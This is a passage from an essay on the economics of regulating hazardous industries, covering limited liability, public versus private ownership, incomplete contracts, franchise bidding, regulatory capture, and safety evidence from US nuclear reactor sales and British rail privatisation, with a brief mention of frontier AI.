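If the pumps turn out to be expensive, the winning firm loses £35 million. The theorem requires it to accept the loss and build the pumps anyway. In practice a firm can lose only so much before it goes bankrupt, a limit known as limited liability. Sappington and Stiglitz give the example of national defence, where a country that loses a war suffers far more than any contractor could pay in compensation, so no financial penalty can make the contractor as careful as the country would like.

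The same gap exists for any firm that could cause an accident costing more than the firm is worth. In another invented example, a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $200 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Society gains 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, so the precaution is worth twice its cost. The firm can lose only $20 billion before it goes bankrupt and other people bear the rest, so its own gain is 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion. A firm that considers only its own money will not spend $1 billion to gain $0.2 billion. It would need at least $100 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

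Its managers might take the precaution anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputations. But the government cannot get the result it wants by raising the penalty for an accident, because an accident already costs the firm everything it has.

A regulator can do better by penalising the missing precaution instead of the accident. Skipping the precaution saves the firm $1 billion and adds an expected loss of $0.2 billion, so the firm comes out $0.8 billion ahead. If it were certain to be caught, a fine of slightly more than $0.8 billion would persuade it to take the precaution, and a firm with $20 billion could pay that fine. This is a strong argument for safety regulation even where courts work well and accident victims can sue. The argument depends on the regulator knowing which precaution to require and being able to see whether the firm has taken it, which was the difficulty at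 Davis-Besse.

### Public managers escape most of the cost too

State ownership does not close the liability gap, even though a state can bear a $200 billion loss that would bankrupt a company. A manager decides whether to replace a valve, and a public manager who gets it wrong stands to lose only a job and perhaps a pension. Sappington and Stiglitz acknowledge that governments can impose only limited penalties on their own officials, and that public enterprises hand much of their work to private contractors. They conclude that limited liability weakens incentives under both public and private ownership, and that it does not by itself show that the state should run the plant.

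*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared public and private facilities under two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The records covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities from 2001 to 2011, according to Government Executive (2015), a news outlet for US federal managers. Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and regulators were less likely to punish public facilities for violations.

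In Konisky and Teodoro's explanation, a private utility can usually recover the cost of a new filter from its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Fines also work badly on a public body because the public pays them, and regulators cannot credibly threaten to close it. The Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy for polluting. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority resisted two environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam, lost repeatedly in court, and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

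These are averages for routine pollution and water quality, so they may be a poor guide to rare disasters. Some public facilities also have harder jobs because they serve places and people that private firms avoid. Konisky warned against simple conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Still, the study complicates the claim that governments can easily intervene in firms they own. A minister can, but a regulator may find a public operator harder to discipline than a private one. Konisky and Teodoro quote Wilson and Rachal's 1977 conclusion that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

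### What no contract can specify

A contract for running a reactor would have to cover events such as acid eating through steel in a way nobody has seen before. Sappington and Stiglitz point out that many such events are virtually impossible to foresee, especially when the technology is complicated and changes often, as in defence. The government and the firm therefore have to negotiate as the work proceeds. By then the firm knows much more about the work than any potential replacement does, so it is in a strong position to demand more money.

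*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the extreme example of a government that sells its nuclear weapons to a private company, with a contract on how to use them in an emergency. The company could find a gap in the contract and withhold the weapons until the government paid it an enormous sum. A general who works for the state could try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion alone. It would have to wait for the company to clearly breach its contract, and by then it might be too late.

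Most gaps in contracts are duller than this and concern quality. Hart and colleagues model a manager who provides a service, such as a prison, under a contract that covers only the basics. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after the extra costs. The benefit to society and the cost of the service are then:

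B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Neither kind of change breaks the contract. The prison's owner decides whether to make a change, and when the manager and the government have to bargain, they split the gain equally.

A private manager who owns the prison can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the whole saving while bearing none of the harm to quality. To be paid for an improvement, however, the manager has to negotiate with the government and gets half of the improvement's value. A public manager needs the government's approval for both cost cuts and improvements, and so has to take the harm to quality into account. But the government can replace a public manager and still get part of the gain from that manager's ideas. λ is the share of the gain it would lose without that manager, so λ is 1 if the manager is irreplaceable and 0 if anyone could take over.

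The table shows what each manager gains from one more unit of effort, where c′, b′ and β′ are the extra saving, harm and improvement from that unit. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so managers keep adding effort until the gain falls to 1.

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ | β′ |
| Private owner | c′ | ½β′ |
| Public employee | ½λ(c′ − b′) | ½λβ′ |

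In this model, a private owner cuts costs too much because he ignores the resulting harm to quality (b′), while a public employee does too little both to cut costs and to improve quality. Private provision is therefore always cheaper, but its quality may be better or worse. It is clearly the better choice where cost-cutting does little harm, as in rubbish collection. Hart and colleagues also include weapons manufacture, because a buyer can write a weapon's performance into the contract and new designs matter a great deal. Public provision is better where the harm nearly cancels the saving, as long as quality improvements are unimportant or public managers have nearly as much reason to make them as private owners do.

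Their main case is American prisons, where private operators were perhaps 10% cheaper, largely because they paid guards less. Contracts could be very detailed. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, and one Tennessee contract required the operator to earn its accreditation. But the standards had little to say about the quality of guards and were vague about when guards could use force. Tennessee's own evaluation compared a private prison with two state ones over fifteen months:

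| | Private prison | State prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to prisoners and staff | 214 | 21 and 51 |
| Uses of force | 30 | 4 and 6 |

The state nevertheless judged all three prisons to be of very high quality, and noted that they might have recorded incidents differently. At a detention centre in New Jersey, a company called ESMOR won a federal contract partly by assuming lower wages. It hired guards who had guarded goods in warehouses. The contract allowed this but required more training than ESMOR gave them. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had officials on site but failed to enforce the contract.

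This evidence is thin, as Hart and colleagues acknowledge. The model is more useful for explaining why the problem arises than the prison figures are for estimating how common it is. The model also applies to regulated firms, because regulations are an incomplete contract too. A reactor owner who cuts maintenance in ways the licence does not cover is in the same position as the prison operator.

The model is probably too favorable to private ownership when the technology is dangerous. Hart and colleagues assume that cost-cutting never does more harm than it saves, but the firm that skips the $1 billion precaution adds $2 billion to the expected damage. A private owner would make this cut, while a public manager would need approval from the government, which would have good reason to refuse.

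That last step assumes an honest and competent government. When Hart and colleagues drop this assumption, politicians may choose between public and private ownership for their own benefit. A corrupt politician will tend to privatise, because a contractor with a long and profitable deal can pay a larger bribe than a prison warden whom the government can replace. A politician who wants to reward a public-sector union will keep the service public.

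### Whose preferences the payment should reflect

The town in the pump example knew that a second pump was worth £60 million, but nobody has a figure like that for a reactor. People disagree about how much cheap electricity would justify a slightly higher chance of an accident, and many have never thought about it. Sappington and Stiglitz give two reasons why a government might not know V(Q). It may be trying to combine the wishes of many people, which the political system communicates badly, or the product may be so new and changing so quickly that nobody has settled views on it.

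The remedy depends on which of these is the problem. If people know what they want and can easily judge what they get, the government can leave them to buy from competing firms, because customers of a bad bakery, for example, can go elsewhere. Customers of a monopoly have no other supplier to compare it with. With a public good such as defence, no individual has enough reason to spend time checking the supplier's work, although everyone would benefit if somebody did. If people don't yet know what they want, as Sappington and Stiglitz think is often true of education, it may be worth keeping it easy for the government to intervene, because what counts as good service will keep changing.

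Different parts of the government also want different things. Congress acts for the public but may serve itself, and it shares control with agencies that have their own aims. If one agency rewards a power company for low bills and another for low emissions, the company responds to the sum of the two rewards, which may not match anything voters wanted.

Even a perfect auction would fix the payment once and for all, so a firm that signed in 1990 would go on serving the preferences of 1990, even if citizens later became more worried about accidents. Citizens would have influence only at the time of the auction. Sappington and Stiglitz consider giving the public a continuing direct say over the producer. This would help to keep watch on both the firm and Congress, but it would also weaken the credible commitment that investors want from Congress. The same conflict exists under regulation, although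 regulators at least review the terms from time to time.

### Regulation between the two forms of ownership

Sappington and Stiglitz place regulation between public ownership and unregulated private ownership. A regulator studies the firm continuously, so it can intervene with less effort than a government that starts with no knowledge of the firm. The firm still has legal protection. American utilities, for instance, are entitled to a fair rate of return on their investment, which makes it harder for a government to take that investment. This protection is incomplete because a regulator can use its power to set prices to take the owners' money.

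A hypothetical example shows why a moderate intervention cost can be better than a low one. Suppose intervening in a power company costs a government 1 if it owns the company, 5 if the company is private and regulated, and 20 if it is private with no regulator. The government has three occasions on which it could intervene, and it does so whenever its own gain, which is mostly votes, exceeds the cost.

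| What the government could order | Government's gain | Society's gain | Public ownership (cost 1) | Regulation (cost 5) | No regulator (cost 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy expensive coal from a marginal constituency | 2 | −15 | Orders it | Does not | Does not |
| Replace worn safety pumps early | 8 | 10 | Orders it | Orders it | Does not |
| Shut down a cracked reactor | 15 | 40 | Orders it | Orders it | Does not |
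| Net result for society | | | 32 | 40 | 0 |

Under public ownership, society gets −15 + 10 + 40 = 35 from the three interventions and pays 3 for them, which leaves 32. Under regulation, the coal order is no longer worth its cost, so society gets 50 and pays 10, which leaves 40. With no regulator, the government does not intervene. Shutting the reactor would bring society 40 at a cost of 20, but the government would gain only 15 from it.

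This result depends on the numbers. If the coal order does much less damage, −3 instead of −15, public ownership comes out ahead by 44 to 40, and the two are equal when the damage is 7. So the case for a regulator depends partly on how bad a minister's worst orders are likely to be. Tutton's history shows that British ministers intervened often, but not whether the damage was closer to 3 or to 15. The case also depends on the cost of each intervention staying reasonably low, and that cost can change over time. If lawyers and appeals raised it from 5 to 9, the government would shut the reactor but leave the worn pumps alone, and society would be left with 31, slightly less than under public ownership.

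The example also shows how intervention costs can block citizens' influence. Suppose the government's gain from shutting the reactor rises from 15 to 19 because voters are alarmed. Without a regulator, the reactor still stays open. Under public ownership, the government responds to much weaker pressure, including a mining town's demands that the rest of the country would not support.

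## How the costs of regulatory oversight arise and change

In the power company example, the regulator could intervene cheaply because it already knew the company. It had gained that knowledge by watching the company all the time, including in years when it did not intervene. The cost of oversight consists of getting information, making and revising rules, enforcing them, and defending decisions. A regulator that spends less on one of these often has to spend more on another.

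### What the money pays for

A plant's engineers know the state of its pipes, but a regulator has to ask them or inspect the pipes itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does both. Its resident inspectors work at the plant, watching operations and reading maintenance records, and the company that runs the plant employs people to keep those records and answer the inspectors' questions. Information costs more to get when the technology is unfamiliar or when a firm would lose money by being frank. The regulator also needs expertise to use it. The inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant saw the acid deposits but didn't know what they could mean, so the NRC got little for the money it had spent on stationing them there.

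Waiting for complaints is cheaper than looking for mistakes. Spiller (2011), in *Transaction Cost Regulation*, cites a 1984 article by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz on how legislators supervise agencies. Legislators can send out "police patrols" to look for mistakes, or rely on "fire alarms", which interest groups pull when an agency does something they dislike. McCubbins and Schwartz expected alarms to work better. A regulator supervising a firm has the same choice. Alarms work well for electricity bills, which every customer sees, but badly for a cavity in a reactor vessel head, which nobody outside the plant could have noticed.

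Writing a rule takes engineers, lawyers and months of consultation. Firms pay for their own submissions and for any equipment the rule requires. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, note that a 1946 law let American commissions make rules for a whole industry, yet most state utility commissions still work case by case, much as a court does. One rule for fifty similar firms ought to be cheaper than fifty cases, but if the firms' designs differ or keep changing, a general rule soon fits few of them. Regulators can also save money by not writing a rule, as the NRC did for shutdown decisions, but the saving lasts only until they need one in the middle of a dispute.

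To enforce a rule, a regulator has to prove that a firm broke it and then impose a penalty. The firm pays the fine or loses output, and both sides pay for the investigation. Enforcement is hardest when the penalty would hurt the people the regulator is protecting. A regulator can hardly close a city's only waterworks, for example, whereas a food inspector can close a dirty bakery without leaving anyone hungry.

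The regulator must also defend its decisions in court and to politicians. The cost of doing so rises with the money at stake and the number of people entitled to object, and it varies a great deal between countries, as Thatcher's counts of court cases in Britain and Germany showed. It includes staff time as well as lawyers' fees, because an engineer who spends a month preparing evidence for a hearing can't inspect anything that month.

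The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the firms it licenses, and British utility regulators charge licence fees too. A monopoly whose prices follow its costs will pass these fees on to its customers, along with the cost of the staff who answer the regulator's questions. A firm with competitors may have to cover some of the cost from its profits.

A saving in one part of regulatory oversight can lead to costs in another. At Davis-Besse, the NRC saved on inspections and then had to argue about the shutdown date with incomplete evidence.

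### Few firms and frequent revisions

Some of a regulator's expertise costs the same no matter how many firms it regulates. Suppose a regulator needs $100 million a year for a laboratory and specialist staff before it revises any rules, and it divides the bill equally among the firms. Each firm pays $2 million a year if there are 50 firms, and $20 million if there are five.

Suppose a full revision of the rules costs another $50 million. In an industry that changes slowly, the regulator might do this every ten years, at an average of $5 million a year. If the technology changes quickly, the regulator might have to revise the rules every year.

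| Annual cost to each firm | 50 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise alone | $2m | $20m |
| With a revision every ten years | $2.1m | $21m |
| With a revision every year | $3m | $30m |

In this example, the number of firms matters far more than the pace of change. Frontier AI has few developers and changes rapidly, so it belongs near the bottom right of the table.

A bill of $30 million would be trivial to a firm with revenue of $10 billion but ruinous to a new one, so established firms may not mind it much. *Coase and the Transaction Cost Approach to Regulation* (Moszoro and Spiller, 2016) summarises the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries "acquire" regulation from politicians, partly because it can keep new rivals out. A regulator with five fee-payers also has reason to worry about one of them closing, because the other four would then each have to pay $25 million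 for expertise alone.

### Spending more and regulating better

None of these figures measures how well a regulator does its job. Britain's competition authorities far outspent France's in 2000, which suggests that the British could examine more mergers, but not that they judged them correctly. Low costs also do not show that a regulator is efficient, because a regulator that never challenges anyone will have few legal bills.

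It is possible to compare what customers paid before and after a pricing decision, but serious accidents are too rare for a similar comparison. Suppose that a country has 100 reactors, and that more expensive oversight halves each reactor's annual chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The chance of a decade without an accident would rise from about 37% to about 61%. A decade without accidents would therefore be only weak evidence that the more expensive oversight was working, and one accident would be only weak evidence that it had failed.

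Judging a safety regulator requires looking at smaller signs, such as whether inspectors find faults before the operator reports them and whether the operator then repairs them. Firms and regulators can both learn to make such numbers look good, but the numbers are still better evidence of safety than the size of the budget.

### Replacing the regulator with a contract

If oversight is expensive, a government might prefer to hold an auction and rely on the resulting contract instead. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) quotes Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 wanted companies to compete for the right to supply a whole city with water. He thought the winner might do it for little more than two pence per house per week.

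The economist Harold Demsetz revived the argument in 1968. A town may need only one set of pipes, but many firms can bid to run them. If the contract goes to the firm that offers customers the lowest price, competition should keep the price down without a regulator. In 1972 the legal scholar Richard Posner recommended that cities sell cable television franchises in this way. In Sappington and Stiglitz's auction, by contrast, firms bid a sum of money rather than a price to customers.

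Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied that a franchise contract would bring back most of the costs it was supposed to remove. Any long contract will have gaps, so the city and the firm have to renegotiate it when costs or technology change, and by then the losing bidders are no longer competing. A fixed price will soon be wrong, and someone has to check the firm's costs if the price follows them. The city also has to monitor quality. Replacing a firm that performs badly involves delay and litigation, and the officials who chose it may not want to admit their mistake.

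Short contracts avoid some of these costs because the city can change the terms at each renewal. But the current firm has an advantage over its rivals because its staff know the equipment. If a rival does win, the two firms have to agree on a price for the pipes, and an owner who expects to lose them has little reason to maintain them well. For dangerous equipment, poor maintenance could be a worse problem than the paperwork of regulation.

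| Part of the cost | With a regulator | With a franchise contract |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Inspections and reports | Checking costs and quality, and valuing the equipment at renewal |
| Rules | Writing and revising them | Writing the contract and renegotiating it |
| Enforcement | Penalties and orders | Proving a breach and finding another operator |
| Defence | Appeals and political criticism | Lawsuits, and criticism of how the city chose the winner |

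The city will probably need a permanent office, much like a regulator, to do the work in the right-hand column. Williamson therefore described regulation as a very incomplete long-term contract, in which the firm can expect a fair return overall and accepts new terms as circumstances change. An advantage of regulation is that the two sides don't have to negotiate each change from the beginning.

Bidding also reflects public preferences poorly. Posner suggested that bidders first sign up customers and that the franchise go to whoever secured the most revenue. In an example from Moszoro and Spiller, 40% of customers choose a cheap, basic service. The other 60% want something better but split evenly among four similar offers. Each of these gets only 15%, so the basic service can win even though most customers wanted a better one.

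Williamson complained that economists usually treated regulation with "disdain and contempt". His more general point was that finding faults in regulation does not show that an alternative would do better, because the alternative will have faults too. The comparison has to consider how the alternative would work in the particular industry, with real officials and firms that look after their own interests. The same test applies to people who defend regulators. A badly run contract cannot fairly be compared with a regulator that always has enough inspectors and never gives in to pressure.

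Competitive bidding for a long-term contract sometimes works, though it led to many problems in Williamson's example, a cable television franchise in Oakland, California. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* examines a thirty-year contract to run, maintain and renew the London Underground's power network. It finds that bidding was feasible, had advantages and did not lead to the problems seen in Oakland. One reason may be that the Underground was buying for itself and could judge what it got, whereas a city buys on behalf of thousands of households.

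Crocker and Masten argue that where a firm must make large investments for one particular customer or place, a long contract suits simple and stable conditions, while complicated or uncertain conditions favour regulation. The technology that costs most to regulate is therefore also the hardest to govern by contract, so high oversight costs alone are not a reason to prefer a contract.

### Why regulation becomes rigid

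Spiller traces many of regulation's hearings, forms and appeals to two dangers. One is governmental opportunism, the kind of squeeze that the investors in the reservoir feared. Governments are most tempted to do this when the investment is sunk, so the owner can't move it or sell it for another use, and when nearly every voter is a customer.

San Francisco agreed in 1882 to pay its private water company $2.50 a month for each fire hydrant, according to Spiller, who draws on work by Masten. In 1895 the city raised the payment to $5 in return for investment in the network, but from 1898 it made a series of cuts that brought the payment down to $1.75. The company called the cuts a breach of trust.

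Governments can also take an operator's money through methods that look like ordinary regulation. The Argentine province of Tucumán granted a private water concession in 1995 and terminated it two years later, after the company had tried to withdraw. In between, according to Spiller's reading of the arbitration award, the province tried to force prices down through regulatory decisions, laws, decrees, press releases and letters from the ombudsman. He calls the case "probably an extreme" example. A fine for poor quality can serve the same purpose, so an operator may fight an honest safety order because it suspects the regulator is trying to take its money.

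Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, set out when a government will give in to the temptation. It gains some political support, B, by squeezing the company. It also loses reputation and future investment, a direct cost D, and it may pay an institutional cost, I, for ignoring courts or proper procedure. It squeezes the company if

B > D + I.

Suppose B is 10, D is 4 and I is 3. The government goes ahead with the squeeze because B is greater than D + I, which is 7. If the law now requires a published draft, a hearing and an appeal, I might rise to 8. D + I would then be 12, and the squeeze would no longer be worthwhile. Much of what looks like red tape deters squeezes in this way, but a justified price cut or safety order has to go through the same hearing and appeal.

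Spiller expects investors who don't trust the government to prefer projects that pay back quickly and to spend as little as possible on maintenance, so a firm's fear about prices can endanger the public. State ownership doesn't remove the government's temptation to take money from a utility. Aubert and Laffont describe how the British Treasury used the nationalised telephone service as a source of revenue for decades, which helps to explain its poor quality and long waiting lists.

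The other danger is third-party opportunism, in which rivals or interest groups attack a regulatory deal because they gain from discrediting it. An opposition politician might want the minister's job, and a competitor might want the contract. Their accusations can do damage even if the deal was legal and honest, because the public can't easily check. Complicated deals are harder to defend. Spiller suggests that the protests over a water concession in Cochabamba, Bolivia, may be an example.

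Officials who expect such attacks avoid anything that looks like a favour. A regulator and a firm that trusted each other could settle many problems with a conversation, as two companies with a long relationship often do. But a private conversation looks suspicious when public money or safety is involved, so the regulator insists on written procedures and simple payment terms that are easy to explain. The firm wants them too, because it may have to defend the deal after the officials who signed it have left. Both sides then find it harder to adapt to unexpected events, and they go to court more often than private partners would.

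The balance between the two dangers varies by country. Spiller expects governmental opportunism to be worst where little restrains the executive, and third-party opportunism to be strongest in open democracies where opponents can organise freely. He also thinks this explains some differences in the form regulation takes. Britain, with its centralised government and independent courts, protects investors through licences that the courts will uphold. The United States, where power is more divided, relies on judges to check whether agencies followed proper procedure.

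### When red tape is worth having

Spiller concludes that the apparent inefficiency of regulation is an "equilibrium response to its hazards", meaning that the people involved have adapted to real dangers that would return if the procedures were removed. He appeals to a later version of Williamson's test, under which an arrangement is inefficient only if someone can describe a better one that people could put into practice.

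This argument usefully corrects the habit of counting pages of regulation and calling them waste, but it can be used to excuse almost anything. Any tedious form might be protecting somebody from something, and its survival doesn't prove that it is. It may survive because nobody has got round to abolishing it, or because it keeps out competitors, as Stigler would suspect.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Spiller acknowledges that studies comparing countries have trouble separating the effects of institutions from the effects of whatever produced them. Werner Troesken argued that American states took over utility regulation from cities in the early 1900s partly to stop the cities from exploiting the companies, but Masten has challenged that account. Spiller also offers a prediction that he left to future researchers to test. He expects that regulation in Mexico and Japan became more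 rigid after the parties that had governed each country for decades lost power, because rivals could then attack officials more effectively.

It therefore makes sense to judge procedures one at a time, by asking what would probably happen without them. The duty to publish reasons is easy to defend on this test. Writing down its reasons at Davis-Besse would have taken the NRC little effort, and outsiders could then have checked them. A requirement that a firm send the same data to three agencies in three formats is harder to defend.

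### Several agencies and one firm

Firms often have to report to several agencies. Estache and Martimort argue in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions* that economists should treat the government as many bodies, each with its own constituency and its own powers over the firm, rather than as a single body with a single aim. In the English water industry, for example, separate bodies have dealt with prices, drinking water quality and the environment. One may want lower bills while another wants a new treatment works, and the company has to ask which of them will pay for the new works.

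This division adds to every part of the oversight cost. The company answers similar questions twice, the agencies have to reconcile their rules, and each may have to defend itself against the other's supporters. It can still be worth the money, because a firm that wants to hide a problem has to mislead or win over several agencies instead of one, and an agency that is lenient with the firm risks being exposed by another. Aubert and Laffont suggest that Congress may have had a similar aim in 1914, when it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to do work that overlapped with the Justice Department's. The official explanation was that the department was overworked, but a new bureau inside the department could have solved that.

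The British plan to merge Ofwat's work with that of three other bodies carries the opposite risk. A single regulator can weigh customers' bills against sewage pollution without consulting another regulator, and should be cheaper for the companies to deal with. But if the companies win it over, there will be no second regulator to object.

### How an agency changes with age

A regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years usually find it easier to cooperate. The regulator learns how the plant works and which of the firm's claims to trust, but improper deals also become easier. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models how this repeated contact can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firm instead of the public.

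In this kind of model, the legislature relies on the agency to learn the firm's costs. If those costs are low, the agency could conceal this and let the firm keep a larger profit, and the firm could later reward agency officials, perhaps with jobs. No court would enforce such a bargain, so each side has to trust the other to keep it.

Suppose a firm promises an agency official one favour a year in return for the agency's silence. Each favour costs the firm $3 million, and the silence is worth $10 million a year to it. If the official is about to leave and nobody else will learn of the broken promise, the firm saves $3 million by breaking it. If the two expect to deal with each other for ten more years, the firm would give up $7 million a year by breaking its promise, so it keeps it. A new agency has no history with the firm, so the bargain is risky for both at first and becomes less so as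 they get to know each other.

A legislature that foresees this can give a young agency wide discretion and reduce it as the agency ages. When fixed rules determine more of how the firm is treated, the official has fewer favours to sell. But the rules can't take account of everything the official knows, so the public loses some of the benefit of the expertise it pays for. An old agency may therefore look more bureaucratic than a young one even if nobody in it has acted improperly.

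In Martimort's model, how far this goes depends on how much the legislature, the regulator and the firm care about the future and on what each of them knows, so agencies need not all follow this pattern. Davis-Besse fits it only loosely. The NRC was 26 years old when it agreed to the delay and had come to think well of the owner, but outsiders would see the same thing if the NRC had made an honest misjudgement.

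Governments can slow regulatory capture by rotating staff. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant, although each new inspector then has to learn the plant. According to Estache and Martimort, top regulators usually serve terms of four to eight years, often renewable, but shorter terms may sometimes be better. They also question the usual advice to appoint experts instead of politicians, because experts tend to come from the industry and go back to it. Elected regulators are not much more independent, because they represent other interests. Governments can reduce the risk by giving both the executive and the legislature a part in choosing regulators.

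Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003), in *Regulatory Inertia*, find that a regulator free from political control has more opportunity to collude with an interest group, so preventing capture costs today's politicians more. In return, policy is more stable, because a new majority has more difficulty changing it. An investor in a reservoir would welcome that stability, but voters who become more worried about accidents and elect a government that shares their concern will get less change than they voted for.

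## Safety under private operators and the regulators that failed

Many people who worry about accidents suspect that a private owner will save money on safety. The model by Hart, Shleifer and Vishny predicts this wherever a contract or licence has gaps. Testing this requires consistent records from before and after a change of ownership, which few industries have. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) describes a search for studies of how privatisation had affected health and safety in any industry in the OECD countries since 1945. The search found 13,359 possibly relevant titles, but only 11 studies had usable findings. American nuclear reactors and British trains are two of the better-measured cases.

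### American reactors under new owners

Until the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States. State regulators usually set the utilities' prices to cover costs plus a return on investment, so shareholders lost little when a reactor stood idle. Several states then opened electricity generation to competition and encouraged utilities to sell their power stations. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the country's 103 reactors passed to independent power producers, which sell electricity at wholesale market prices.

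Most of these reactors passed from one kind of private owner to another, with exceptions such as the two that the New York Power Authority, a public body, sold in 2000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected the reactors before and after the sales. The case therefore shows what happened when an owner's profit came to depend on output while the safety regulator stayed the same. It is weak evidence about what happens when a government sells a reactor, and even weaker evidence about what happens when there is no regulator.

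Output rose a great deal. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) summarises research by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points, mainly because reactors spent fewer days shut down. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2011), Davis and Wolfram valued the gain at about $2.5 billion a year.

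Each extra hour of operation brought a typical plant about $120,000 in profit. A two-day shutdown for an inspection therefore costs the owner nearly $6 million, which is a reason to postpone it. But the prospect of lost profit also gives the owner a reason to prevent breakdowns, since a serious fault can keep a reactor shut for months. Nobody can tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tried to measure how the sale of reactors affected their safety. She used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the unsold ones. Looking only at the sold reactors before and after their sale would be misleading, because safety might have changed everywhere for other reasons.

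| Safety events per reactor per year | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold reactors | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsold reactors | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Estimated effect of being sold | | | −0.2 |

The sold reactors improved by 0.5, but the unsold reactors also improved by 0.3, so the estimated effect of the sale is only 0.2. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales. The assumption fails if, for example, the sold reactors were already about to improve. Hausman adjusted for differences in the reactors' technology and size, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

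Hausman looked at four measures: unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction, fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and the radiation dose that workers received. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. She describes the estimates as noisy, because unsafe events are rare, but she got similar results when she varied the statistical model.

Five years later, Lei and Tsai (2019) challenged the finding in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. They corrected what they saw as problems with the data and method in research on emergency shutdowns, and the effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008, it was no longer significant. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*, in the same volume of *Energy Economics*.

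A result that depends on two years is weak evidence that the new owners made reactors safer. However, the dispute is about whether safety improved or stayed much the same, and neither side found that it got worse, even though the reactors ran for more of the year.

Hausman's explanation for her result depends on the regulator. An owner who earns $120,000 an hour has a lot to lose if the NRC closes the plant, so it has good reason to avoid anything that might lead to a closure. She warns that the result might not hold if regulation weakened. It might also fail at a plant that is about to close for good, because its owner has few future profits to protect. Because of limited liability, the owner would never bear the full cost of a catastrophe.

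Some separate evidence suggests that scrutiny by the regulator matters for safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. This is a correlation, so the longer reviews may not have caused the better records.

### British trains before and after privatisation

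From April 1994, the British government divided British Rail into about 100 organisations and transferred them to private owners. Evans compared the number of accidents afterwards with the number that would have happened if British Rail's earlier trend had continued. He did the same for Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987.

| | Trend before privatisation | Accidents expected afterwards | Accidents observed | Difference (standard error) |
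|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns, 1994–2003 | −5.0% a year | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Britain, fatal accidents to individuals, 1994–2003 | −3.6% a year | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Japan, all train accidents, 1987–2006 | −5.0% a year | 452 | 331 | −121 (70) |

The second row covers people who, for example, were struck by trains or fell from them. The standard error indicates how much of a difference could be due to chance. As a rule of thumb, chance is an unlikely explanation if a difference is at least about twice its standard error.

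Evans considers these results strong evidence that privatisation did not make safety worse, though he does not claim that it improved safety. His conclusion is well supported for accidents to individuals, because the difference is more than four times its standard error. Collisions and derailments were too few to support much of a conclusion. The data are compatible with anything from about 12 fewer of these accidents than expected to about 8 more.

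His test was demanding, though, because a fall of 5% a year leaves the accident rate about 40% lower after ten years. A private railway that had only maintained British Rail's 1993 level of safety would have failed it.

### The crash at Ladbroke Grove

By far the worst of the nine fatal train accidents happened on 5 October 1999, when two commuter trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London. Turner (2024) puts the toll at 31 dead and more than 400 injured. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) acknowledged that because of this crash, deaths in train accidents were higher than the old trend predicted, even though the number of accidents was lower. He saw no reason to blame privatisation for its severity.

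That is reasonable, since the death toll in a collision depends partly on luck. Whether privatisation made the collision more likely is a separate question. Public Finance's *Railtrack slammed on safety* (2001) reports that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the official inquiry, criticised Railtrack, the private company that had taken over the track and signals, for a "lamentable failure" to take steps that might have prevented the collision.

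The driver of one train had passed a red signal, SN109, apparently believing it was clear. Eight other drivers had passed the same signal at red since 1993, according to Railway Gazette. *Ladbroke Grove account*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, cites a mathematician's evidence to the inquiry that such errors happened at SN109 about twice a year on average. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in any year is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%.

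The earlier errors also made the last one more dangerous. The signaller waited to see whether the driver would stop, as the other eight had, instead of sending an emergency radio message at once. Cullen thought an immediate message might well have prevented the collision.

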